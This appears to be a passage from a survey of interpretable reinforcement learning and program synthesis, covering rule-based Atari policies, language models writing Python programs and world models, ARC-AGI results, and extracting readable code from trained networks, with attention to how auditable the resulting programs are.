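DiPRL matches the network on one of the first five tasks and trails it on the other four, usually by a modest margin. Its large wins are on the last three tasks, where plain PPO is known to struggle, and the paper includes no stronger network method. In the maze, π-PRL's relaxed mixture scored 363 before extraction, so the best policy there could not be read as a program.

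DiPRL received named measurements, such as the pole's angle, and a language without loops or memory. Its programs have few lines but contain many numbers. LunarLander has eight measurements, so each condition contains nine numbers, and four conditions contain 36. Nobody has tested whether people understand these programs.

### Rules that someone edited

Logical rules are easier to read than weighted sums. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained a network whose nodes gradually turn into ANDs and ORs. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. For example, a node with two inputs, each with a weight of 6, acts as an AND if it subtracts 6 from the weighted sum, because the result is 6 when both inputs are true and −6 when only one is. It acts as an OR if it adds 6 instead, because one true input is then enough to make the result positive. After training, software removes unnecessary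 connections and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, and each node becomes a rule. Unlike ∂ILP, the method needs no rule templates.

The simplest learned policy is for a short corridor in which one position reverses the controls. It goes left in position 1 and right everywhere else. On harder tasks, rounding reduced performance. In Blackjack, the network won 42.2% of games before translation, and the extracted rules won 40.8%. An ordinary network that also chose its actions at random from its learned probabilities won 42.8%. In a taxi game, direct training failed, so Baugh and colleagues trained the system to imitate an ordinary network. After rounding, it could not finish from about 3 of the 300 starting situations.

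One failure came from an OR node with three inputs. Before rounding, a false input with a weight of 4.33 outweighed a true one with a weight of 0.76. Rounding changed both weights to 6, so the true input was enough to make the node true, and the program chose two actions at once.

The task where editing worked is a corridor with three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 solved it and 25 yielded usable rules, all of which took the agent to the goal in the fewest possible steps. Baugh and colleagues then changed how the task ends. The agent had to operate the goal from the cell in front of it in one version, and while standing on it in the other. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed both. The researchers rewrote the rules by hand, ending with four short ones for each version, and the agent again took the fewest possible steps without retraining.

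The edit still took some work. The system creates its conditions from a three-by-three view of the grid and gives them names like "a_12", so a person has to look up which cells each one refers to. The editors had also designed both the corridor and the learning method, so hardly anyone could have been better placed to make the change.

### Atari games and the wrong paddle

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023) presents NUDGE, a system that learns logical policies for playing Atari games. NUDGE uses a trained network to guide a search for candidate rules, then adjusts the weight of each rule by gradient descent. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one rule amounts to "fire left if a visible enemy is at the same depth, to the left, and the submarine faces left". NUDGE can only combine predicates that someone has supplied,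 such as "same depth", so part of its skill comes from whoever supplied them.

The best example of a readable policy exposing a fault comes from Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes the positions of the paddles and the ball, computes relations such as distance and speed, trains a small network on them and converts that network into a decision tree. The tree showed that the agent was relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so its height is a good substitute for the ball's.

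Ordinary networks had learned the same trick, but neither their scores nor heat maps of what influenced them revealed it. When the researchers hid the opponent, the networks could no longer catch the ball. The researchers corrected the behaviour in the readable system by removing the opponent from its distance calculations and retraining it.

Readability helped people find this fault but did not prevent it. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that symbolic agents learn the shortcut too, because describing a scene as objects doesn't break the correlation between them. The trees are also hard to read. One published Pong tree from this system has about 30 nested conditions. One condition subtracts the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, and another leads to the same action whether it is true or false.

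*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) prints that tree and argues for using readable rules at a higher level of control. Its system, NEXUS, steers and shoots with neural networks called skills, and uses rules only to choose between skills. In Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if neither applies. A second version lets several rules apply at once and uses a network to choose among the permitted skills, and a third has no rules.

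The table gives average game scores, including scores on simplified versions of the games with the threats removed. PQN is another method for training networks. The scores for Delfosse and colleagues' trees come from earlier papers.

| Policy | Seaquest | Seaquest, no threats | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 915 | 0 | 550 | 150 |
| PQN network | 1,361 | 0 | 950 | 339 |
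| NUDGE rules | 47 | 113 | 1,522 | 1,967 |
| Delfosse and colleagues' trees | 1,055 | 0 | 2,777 | 0 |
| NEXUS, network chooses skills | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 | 551 |
| NEXUS, rules choose skills | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 | 449 |
| NEXUS, rules limit the choice | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 | 675 |

The scores vary a lot between runs, by more than half the average in several cells. The Seaquest rows are still informative because the three NEXUS versions use the same kind of skills. With no enemies left to shoot, the version without rules scored nothing, while the rules sent the submarine after divers. In Kangaroo, the version without rules scored higher on the standard game, but the rules took the agent further towards the goal described in the manual. The zeros for the trees show that being readable was not enough for robustness.

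All the NEXUS versions received the objects' positions directly from the simulator. A language model drafted the skills, their reward functions and the rules from the game's manual, and the researchers then corrected thresholds and priorities. So gradient descent did not learn the most readable part of the system. For Seaquest, Emunds and colleagues count 4 rules with 4 conditions for NEXUS and 16 rules with 46 conditions for NUDGE, but only NUDGE's count covers the whole policy. A reader can tell from the NEXUS rules why the submarine is surfacing, but not whether it will steer into a shark on the way.

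### Comparing 40,000 policies

We can't tell from results on one system at a time whether readable policies have to perform worse. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate existing expert networks for 16 tasks. The simpler policies were weighted sums, decision trees, decision trees with weighted sums as conditions, and very small neural networks.

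They estimated, without human subjects, how easily a person could work through each policy. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain Python, one operation after another, with no loops or array operations. Without this step, large and small policies of the same type got nearly the same scores.

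Policies rank differently for readability under the two proxies. Trees score better on time, because a decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small network can take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues found no general trade-off between interpretability and performance. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best balance. In Pong, a tree offered the best balance, and only fairly simple policies won.

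A good simple policy may not exist for every task, even without a general trade-off. The average imitator fell short of its expert on the simulated robots and the Atari games, and none of the simplified policies solved Seaquest. The best predictor of how interpretable a good policy could be was the number of values describing the situation, which is 20 for Pong and 180 for Seaquest.

The proxies also don't measure whether a tree's conditions make sense. A condition that subtracts a vertical position from a horizontal one takes no longer to compute than a sensible one, so a tree full of such meaningless conditions could score well on both measures.

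### The distance to current agents

Seaquest, the game in which every simplified policy in that comparison failed, has 18 possible actions. Current AI agents built on language models read documents, web pages and code rather than a short list of objects with coordinates, and their actions include writing new documents, pages and code. Their tasks can involve many steps and require them to remember what happened earlier, whereas DiPRL's programs use only the current observation.

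Chess is a useful intermediate case because its positions are already symbolic, so the program needs no vision. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) used Popper to learn logical rules from 1,297 positions in beginners' games. The rules imitated beginners better than random moves did.

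## How capable are systems in which a neural network writes the program?

In NEXUS, the Atari system with the most readable rules, a language model drafted the rules and gradient descent trained only the skills beneath them. The most capable systems that write explicit programs divide the work similarly. Gradient descent trains a neural network to write code, and the system produces the program by repeatedly proposing code, running it and revising it. No gradient has to pass through the program, so it doesn't have to be smooth and can use all the loops, branches and libraries of an ordinary language such as Python.

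### From guided search to a growing library

DeepCoder, which Balog, Gaunt and colleagues described in 2016, used a network to guide a conventional search. From a few input-output examples of a list-processing task, the network estimated how likely each function in a small language was to appear in the solution. For instance, "sort" is likely if every output is in ascending order. The search then tried the likely functions first. In RobustFill, from Devlin and colleagues in 2017, the network wrote the program itself, one symbol at a time, in a language for editing text. It solved 92% of a set of real spreadsheet tasks and still worked when the examples contained typing errors, which made a hand-engineered system fail.

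Both systems had a fixed language, so any task that needed a long program in that language stayed out of reach. DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues published in 2021, extends its own language. It starts with some basic functions and a collection of tasks, and cycles through three phases:

- While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks, trying the ones that its network considers most probable first.
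- In the first "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that recur in the programs it has found and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
- In the second, it trains the network to predict which functions a task's solution will need. The training data are the tasks it has solved plus "fantasies", which are programs that it assembles at random from the library and runs to produce examples.

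The fantasies matter because there are few real tasks, and random programs can supply as many practice problems with known solutions as needed. These problems also get harder as the library grows.

DreamCoder adds a function to its library if doing so shortens the combined description of the library and the programs. As a simplified example, suppose the language has 10 functions and each call in a program is a choice among them. Each call takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to record, so three programs of six calls each take 18 × 3.32 = 59.8 bits. If all three contain the same three-call fragment, DreamCoder can define it once as a new function. The definition takes three calls and each program shrinks to four, for a total of 15 calls. Each call now takes log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits because the language has 11 functions, and the total falls to 51.9 bits. With only one such program, the total would rise from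 19.9 bits to 24.2, so the function would not be worth adding.

The new language makes the next search smaller. A blind search for a six-call program in the old language has 10^6 = 1,000,000 candidates. The same program takes four calls in the new language, so there are 11^4 = 14,641 candidates.

DreamCoder also finds shared code that appears only after programs are rewritten. For example, 5 + 5 and 9 + 9 share only the plus sign, but they can be rewritten as double(5) and double(9). New functions can build on earlier ones. On list-processing tasks, the system learned to find the largest element, then the nth largest, and then to sort. Like ∂ILP's invented predicates, these functions have no meaningful names.

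### Language models that write Python

A language model has been trained on a great deal of Python, so it can propose plausible programs without anyone designing a small language for it. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) present SOAR, which also trains the model on its own attempts, in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. They tested it on the original ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which come with two to ten examples each.

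For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 Python programs and SOAR runs them on the examples. The model then makes 3,000 attempts to repair these programs, using the correct and incorrect outputs. An algorithm divides the attempts between programs that already do well and programs that have had few repair attempts so far.

Most puzzles yield no correct program at this stage, so correct programs alone would provide little training data. SOAR therefore relabels failed programs as solutions to the puzzles they do solve. For example, a program that mirrored a grid when it should have rotated it is a correct solution to a puzzle whose outputs are mirror images. Every failed program that runs becomes a valid training example. The model trains on up to 50 of these per puzzle, and separately on successful repairs, before the next round of search.

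When asked for a program directly, GPT-4.1 solved 8% of the test puzzles and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 21%. The smaller open-weight models that Pourcel and colleagues used solved 1–2% this way, and search raised their scores to 14–26%. Four rounds of training added 10 to 19 points, and further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added another 3 to 5 points. The best result was 52% of the public test set.

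SOAR, however, chooses its answer to a puzzle by a vote among many programs, with each vote weighted by the share of examples the program gets right. If five programs that each fit half of the examples produce the same grid, it scores 2.5 and ranks above a grid produced by two programs that fit every example, which scores 2.0, even though none of the five is a correct account of the puzzle. SOAR submits two grids, as the rules allow, so the lower-ranked grid may still be submitted. But someone auditing the answer would have up to 6,000 programs to consider.

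### Programs that simulate a game

Language models can also write a code world model, a program that predicts how an environment changes. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in English and the records of a few games played at random. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, update the state, award points and detect the end of the game. Each recorded move became a test, and the model revised its code until it passed every test or ran out of attempts.

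A conventional planner, Monte Carlo tree search, then chose the moves. It plays out many continuations inside the simulated game and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. The model also wrote scoring functions to judge positions more quickly. The researchers could not check these functions against recorded data, so they held a tournament to pick the best one.

In card games, the program also has to infer what the other players hold. The model wrote a second function that proposes a hidden history consistent with what the player has seen. In the harder version of the experiment, the hidden cards never appear in the training records, so the only check is to run the proposed history through the world model and see whether it reproduces the player's observations.

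The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played without a written program, in nine of ten games. Five of the ten games had hidden information, and the researchers had invented four. Aguilar Martín (2026) got a similar result on a smaller scale in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. In Connect Four, search using a world model written by GPT-5.4-mini won 29 games to 1 against GPT-5.4-mini choosing its own moves. Writing the code and playing the games cost 14 cents in total.

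In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) argue that a player often doesn't need to simulate a whole game. In a chess competition, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. The researchers had the model write a function that checks whether a move is legal, and revise it whenever the game rejected a move. These checkers let through no illegal moves in test runs of 145 text-based games. Using them, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 9 of 16 two-player games against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

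They then asked for a program that, once finished, plays without a language model. This took about 89 rounds of revision per game. The table gives the average reward over 16 one-player games, where the maximum is 1.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Python program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

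The programs' lead over the best language model is narrow. They did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight, so their higher average comes from large margins in a few games. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times at the high setting, because of the cost, and newer models have since overtaken it. The programs were clearly cheaper, costing almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640. Lou and colleagues did not try pure programs on two-player games, where a good player has to anticipate an opponent.

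### Passing every test and still losing

Lehrach and colleagues' method accepts a world model if it predicts every recorded move correctly. The recorded moves are random but the planner's are not, and Aguilar Martín shows how much can go wrong because of this difference.

The experiment uses a small chess-like game from Lehrach and colleagues' paper and adds a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. Games between random players usually end through a blunder long before that, so the rule decides only 2.5% of them, compared with about half of games between competent players.

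A world model without the rule can pass every test drawn from random games, and it is correct on more than 98% of the positions that the planner visits. But a planner using it does not account for the need to be ahead on pieces at move 100. Against an opponent with the correct rules, this planner scored 0.404 per game, counting a draw as half a win, while two players with the correct rules scored about 0.495 against each other. Each figure comes from 2,400 games.

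The chance that a test misses a rule is easy to calculate. If the rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, N random games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. The expected harm is this probability multiplied by the cost of not having the rule:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is 0.0253 and the loss in play is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. With 40 test games, the chance of missing the rule is 0.9747^40 = 0.36, so the danger is 0.36 × 0.091 = 0.033. With 200 games, the chance of missing it falls to 0.006. If a rule comes up once in 1,000 games, it would take about 3,000 test games to reduce that chance to 0.05.

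To isolate the effect of one rule, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program for the main measurement, then repeated the measurement with programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from a description omitting that rule. Nine of the 20 programs passed the test, all in runs where the sampled games happened not to involve the rule. These nine did even worse than the hand-written program, at 0.345. When a sampled game did involve the rule, the program failed the test, but GPT-5.4-mini did not infer the missing rule, even with more examples. With the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and played almost as well as their opponents.

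Small games with complete rules caused no such trouble. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked a program against all 5,478 positions that can arise and found no relevant error. Larger games need to be tested on the positions that matter. In a game designed to expose the problem, a faulty function for guessing hidden information passed 8,156 checks, but a player using it then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a competent player revealed the fault. This method requires a competent player that already has the correct rules. An auditor with the full rulebook could also have found the missing tie-break by reading the code.

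### Many programs fit the same examples

The missing tie-break is one case of a more general difficulty, which is that many programs can fit the same examples. If the only example turns 2 into 4, the program might double its input, square it or add two. More examples rule out some candidates, but *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) starts from the fact that infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. Earlier systems reduced the ambiguity by using a small language in which few programs were possible, whereas Python has no such limit.

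Chan and Cotterell's approach is to ask for the most informative next example. A language model writes a number of candidate programs, and the system gives each a probability based on how likely the model was to write it. It treats programs as the same if they give identical outputs on a fixed sample of inputs. Suppose doubling has probability 0.5, squaring 0.3 and adding two 0.2:

| Next input | Double | Square | Add two | Information gained |
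|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.72 bits |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 1.49 bits |

The system would ask what the program should do with 3, because any answer would settle the matter. It discards the programs the answer contradicts and repeats the process until one group of equivalent programs holds more than half the probability.

They tested this on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions between 2 and 74 lines long, with the functions' names hidden. They compared the method with a language model that chose its own questions and decided when to stop. Both could see up to 30 examples. With ten initial examples, the new method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, the best of six models, from 30% to 42%. The largest gain was 22 points, for Olmo3-7B, while Ministral-8B did worse with the method than without it. All six models are small by current standards, so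 the scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

The system's weak point is its reliance on the language model's probabilities. In the example above, if the model had given doubling a probability of 0.6, the system would have returned it without asking anything. Chan and Cotterell found that every model they tested was overconfident. The group of programs to which it gave the highest probability was right far less often than that probability suggested.

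They also prove a bound on the error of a program f that matches the intended one on N randomly drawn inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which f is wrong is at most

(ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

where p(f) is the probability that the language model gave f in advance. For p(f) = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and N = 256, this comes to (4.6 + 3.0)/256, or 3%. Long programs have much smaller probabilities, which makes the bound looser. It also counts inputs by how often they occur, so the 3% could contain every case that matters, just as the tie-break hid in 2.5% of random games.

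At least anyone who reads an explicit program such as "x * x" can see that it squares its input, and can object if they meant doubling. If the function were encoded in a network's weights, they would find out only by trying an input for which squaring and doubling give different results.

### Learning the rules by playing

A system that can act in its environment can run its own experiments. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a language model do this in games without instructions. The model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The software replays the game's entire history through the program and reports every wrong prediction. The model can then use the program to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal it has set, such as finishing the level or testing a doubtful rule. As the actions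 run, the software compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

Much of the evaluation used ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games on a coloured grid. Its score combines the levels a player completes with the number of actions they take compared with first-time human players, so 100% means human-level efficiency. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% and completed 14 games in its ordinary coding software, where it could already keep notes and run code. In Schema, it scored 99.2% and completed all 25, using 57% as many actions as people.

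To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Notes in English in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past events | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check after each action | 52.4% |

The program therefore added 14 points over notes in English, and checking each prediction added even more. In one game without the check, the model assumed a refuelling station would work twice. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy. In another game, without the replay, the model changed its program to fit the current level, and the program no longer fit earlier ones. The program's agreement with the game's history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%, whereas the complete system ended at 99.6%.

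Schema also did well in MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. Over 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra in Schema collected 33 of 100 gems, compared with a median of 29 for the top 50 human players. It learned early on that the player slides on ice until something stops it, and reused this rule about 25,000 actions later to plan a 38-step route that worked exactly as predicted. The program had 2,012 lines after some 20,000 actions, whereas a version that kept notes in English had 6,133 lines of notes.

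These results seem to conflict with Aguilar Martín's finding that language models translate rules into code but do not infer them. The models in Schema did infer rules, but they had the advantages of being newer, choosing their own experiments, and testing their programs on situations they had reached by trying to win. Even so, Schema's programs have only matched past observations, and they could still lack a rule that has never come into play.

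### ARC-AGI and the case for program synthesis

The ARC-AGI benchmarks can be used to compare systems that write programs with systems that do not. François Chollet created the first benchmark in 2019 and later founded the ARC Prize competition with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argue that language models mostly retrieve solutions to familiar tasks. Their evidence includes the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A program for the cipher works for any shift, but the models they cite could decode only shifts that are common online.

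They argue that gradient descent needs many examples and generalises by interpolating between them. Program search can find an exact rule from very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Chollet compares combining the two to playing chess, where a player uses intuition to pick out a few moves and calculation to check them. Deep learning would provide the intuition, and program search would do the calculation.

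Some results supported program synthesis. In 2020, the winner of the first ARC competition scored 19% by brute-force program search, while GPT-3 scored 0%. In 2024, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs per puzzle. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in January 2025 to pursue "deep learning-guided program synthesis". According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Chollet gave the company "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns as efficiently as people.

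Later results, however, did not favour specialised synthesis systems. The table lists scores on three benchmarks of different difficulty, so scores can be compared only within the same benchmark, and even those may come from different puzzles.

| System | Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force program search | 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, competition | 19% |
| SOAR, Python programs | 2025 | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 52% |
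| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% |
| NVARC, competition winner | November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's setup | September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 99.9% |
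| Claude Fable 5 in Schema | September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 99.2% |

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the top three teams in the 2025 competition all relied on neural networks. They attribute the winner's success to test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights to each new puzzle, so the resulting program is implicit in those weights. SOAR won second prize for its paper, but none of the three highest-scoring systems writes explicit code. The winner had a budget of about $0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher, at a cost that ARC Prize put at $2.20 per puzzle.

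By November 2026, general models had nearly solved the first two benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Gemini 4 model at 98.5% on the first and between 93.8% and 95.8% on the second. Knoop wrongly predicted in 2024 that the solution would come from an outsider, not from a commercial laboratory training massive models.

Chollet's own prediction, that the solution would build directly on program search guided by deep learning, is harder to judge. Chollet and colleagues now describe a model's chain of thought as a natural-language program that the model refines by trying ideas and checking them. On that description, the general models are doing program synthesis. But this is a very loose use of "program", because a chain of thought run on a new input may not follow the same procedure.

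There is better evidence that general models now use some of the method themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for each game, writing a plan, for example, as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When it could run code, it wrote its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Schema's gains also support this. So general models have overtaken specialised synthesisers, but they still benefit from explicit programs.

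They do not seem to be necessary, though, and this matters more for auditing. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, which anyone can read. OpenAI's setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps, which ARC Prize cannot see. With reasoning set to the maximum in both, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in OpenAI's, which also cost less.

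### Programs that control agents

Program-writing models have also improved on the control programs that gradient descent learned directly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a simulated environment and asked it to write a program to act in that environment. They call this source code a "readable world model". Codex could test and revise its programs, but the finished program received only the inputs an ordinary policy would receive and ran without the language model.

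The programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method on 15 of 16 tasks. They also needed far less interaction with the environment. On the key-and-door task DoorKey, they reached an 80% success rate after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a strong method that learns its own neural world model. DreamerV3 did better on both tasks in which a two-legged robot must walk.

The programs were weakest where control has to be precise. In further tests, where the agent had only recorded data to work from, the programs averaged 59.9 on simulated running and hopping, against 80.6 for the best learned method, and 17.4 on tasks with a robotic hand, against 34.8. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found similar results with Gemini 3 Pro, whose programs matched or beat reinforcement learning in 15 of 19 environments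 but did worse on simulated robots controlled by setting the force at each joint.

Few real environments come with their source code, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their tests without it. The programs did worse on eight of the 16 tasks, better on three and equally well on five, but still far outperformed the standard learned policies on most tasks. This comparison may understate the value of the source code, because the environments are public and were probably in the language model's training data. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found their model reproducing a maze from published documentation and had to design a new one. On a kitchen task with few successful demonstrations, programs written with the source code completed all four chores in 92% of attempts, compared with 3% for programs written without it.

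The finished programs are much easier to follow than a network. In a combat task from the game StarCraft, under one rule, a ranged unit retreats when an enemy melee unit comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the ranged unit has just fired. A reader can see how the team avoids losses, but it is less obvious why the thresholds have those values, or why the published code adds a small fixed push in one direction to every retreat during the first 25 steps.

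### The program and the network that wrote it

Zhang and colleagues then changed how much the agents could see. The table gives success or win rates for the original program and for a version that the coding agent revised once without testing it.

| Task | Change | Before the change | Original program after it | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | View cut from 7×7 cells to 5×5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
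| FourRooms (navigation) | View cut from 7×7 cells to 5×5 | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| StarCraft, 3 ranged units against 5 melee | Sight cut from 9 to 5 | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| StarCraft, 8 units and 1 type against 9 | Sight cut from 9 to 5 | 85% | 4% | 2% |
| StarCraft, 8 units and 1 type against 9 | Sight extended from 9 to 15 | 85% | 98% | 71% |
| StarCraft, mixed teams of 8 against 9 | Sight cut from 9 to 5 | 100% | 6% | 34% |

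The navigation programs failed mainly because their input had changed shape, which would also stop most neural networks from working. One revision repaired them. In StarCraft, the input kept its shape, and the revisions were much less reliable. One revision worsened a program that had been performing well despite the change.

An auditor therefore has two things to examine, the finished program and the language model that wrote it. Someone can read, run and test the program, but the model is a neural network with far more weights than any that these programs replace. Reading the program reveals nothing about what the model will write next time.

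How much this matters depends on what the model still does after the program is written. Lou and colleagues' game-playing programs run without further help from the model, so an audit of the code covers everything that chooses a move. In Lehrach and colleagues' system, the code contains the rules of the game and a planner picks the moves, so a reader also has to consider how any mistake in the rules would affect the planner's choices. Schema leaves the most to the language model, which sets the goals, designs the experiments and keeps rewriting the program. Its code predicts the result of each action but doesn't show which goals the model will set.

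One option is to approve a program, freeze it and disconnect the model. The audit then stays valid, but the system can no longer adapt. In DoorKey, the success rate would be zero from when the view narrowed until the model had revised the program and someone had checked the new version.

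## Can a program be extracted from a trained network?

Learning a program directly usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because the programming language restricts what gradient descent can do. To avoid this loss, researchers can instead train an ordinary network and then extract its algorithm as code. They hope to keep the network's capability while giving auditors code they can read. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have proposed building AI systems whose safety people can prove mathematically. Their proposal relies on a step like this, and Tegmark's group at MIT built an automatic version for very small networks.

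### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, call their method MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a set of numbers that serves as memory. One function computes the new state from the old state and the current item, and another computes the output from the state. MIPS has four steps:

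1. It trains larger and larger networks until one gets every test answer right, then works back towards the smallest that does.
2. It simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the hidden state changes no output if the weights that read it undo the change, so each network has endless equivalent forms, and training lands on an arbitrary one. MIPS converts it to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
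3. It turns the network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table saying which state comes next. This is possible because the hidden states often form tight clusters, which MIPS labels with bits or whole numbers. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5 apart, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them in a Python loop.

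A network that had learned to add binary numbers had four clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. With clearer names, the code it wrote amounts to this, where both lines use the old carry:

```
output = carry XOR x XOR y
carry  = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, else 0
```

To add 3 and 1 (binary 11 and 01), the program starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which give output 0 and carry 1. Next, 1 and 0 plus the carry give output 0 and carry 1, and the last carry becomes the leading 1. The result is 100, or 4. This is ordinary column addition, which the network learned from examples alone. With some manual work, Michaud and colleagues proved that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly.

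MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code from examples, solved 30. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. MIPS's score is more informative as a measure of extraction, because the benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. On the 30 tasks that MIPS did not solve, the network had a working algorithm that MIPS failed to recover.

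Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fitted them. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as a continuous quantity, so there were no separate states to label.

The second step, simplification, matters a great deal for readability. When the task is to sum the last five numbers, MIPS normally produces five variables that pass values along and are then added. Without simplification, it produced lines such as "next_a = −b + c + 190", with starting values like 198 and 483. Both versions are explicit programs, but few readers would recognise the second as a sum.

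### A transformer that prints as code

Current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer holds a set of numbers for every token (a word, digit or symbol) in its input. Its attention heads move information between positions, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. At each position, all of these components add their results to the same set of numbers, which makes it hard to tell which component contributed what.

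Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, removed this difficulty by restricting the network before training. Each component reads particular named variables and writes its result to a new one. An attention head must follow a rule such as "at position 3, look at position 2", and either copies one value or counts the matches. A feed-forward layer must act as a lookup table. Training relaxes these choices with the same noisy softmax as the Neural Language Interpreter and gradually sharpens them. Software then prints the result as Python. (Work on weight-sparse transformers applies a milder restriction, forcing most weights to zero.)

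The printed programs scored over 99% on five of seven small tasks, including sorting and reversing up to eight tokens. A program for labelling names in news reports had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. Standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and they led by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. Friedman and colleagues attribute the shortfall more to the training than to the language, because they could write correct programs by hand that gradient descent failed to find. TerpreT had already reported the same problem.

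The programs don't always contain an algorithm that a person would recognise. One sorting program was about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that combine its results. One of its heads looks for a 1 at early positions in the list and a 4 at late positions, and finding that digit makes it a likelier answer at that position. Many such hints together produce a sorted list most of the time.

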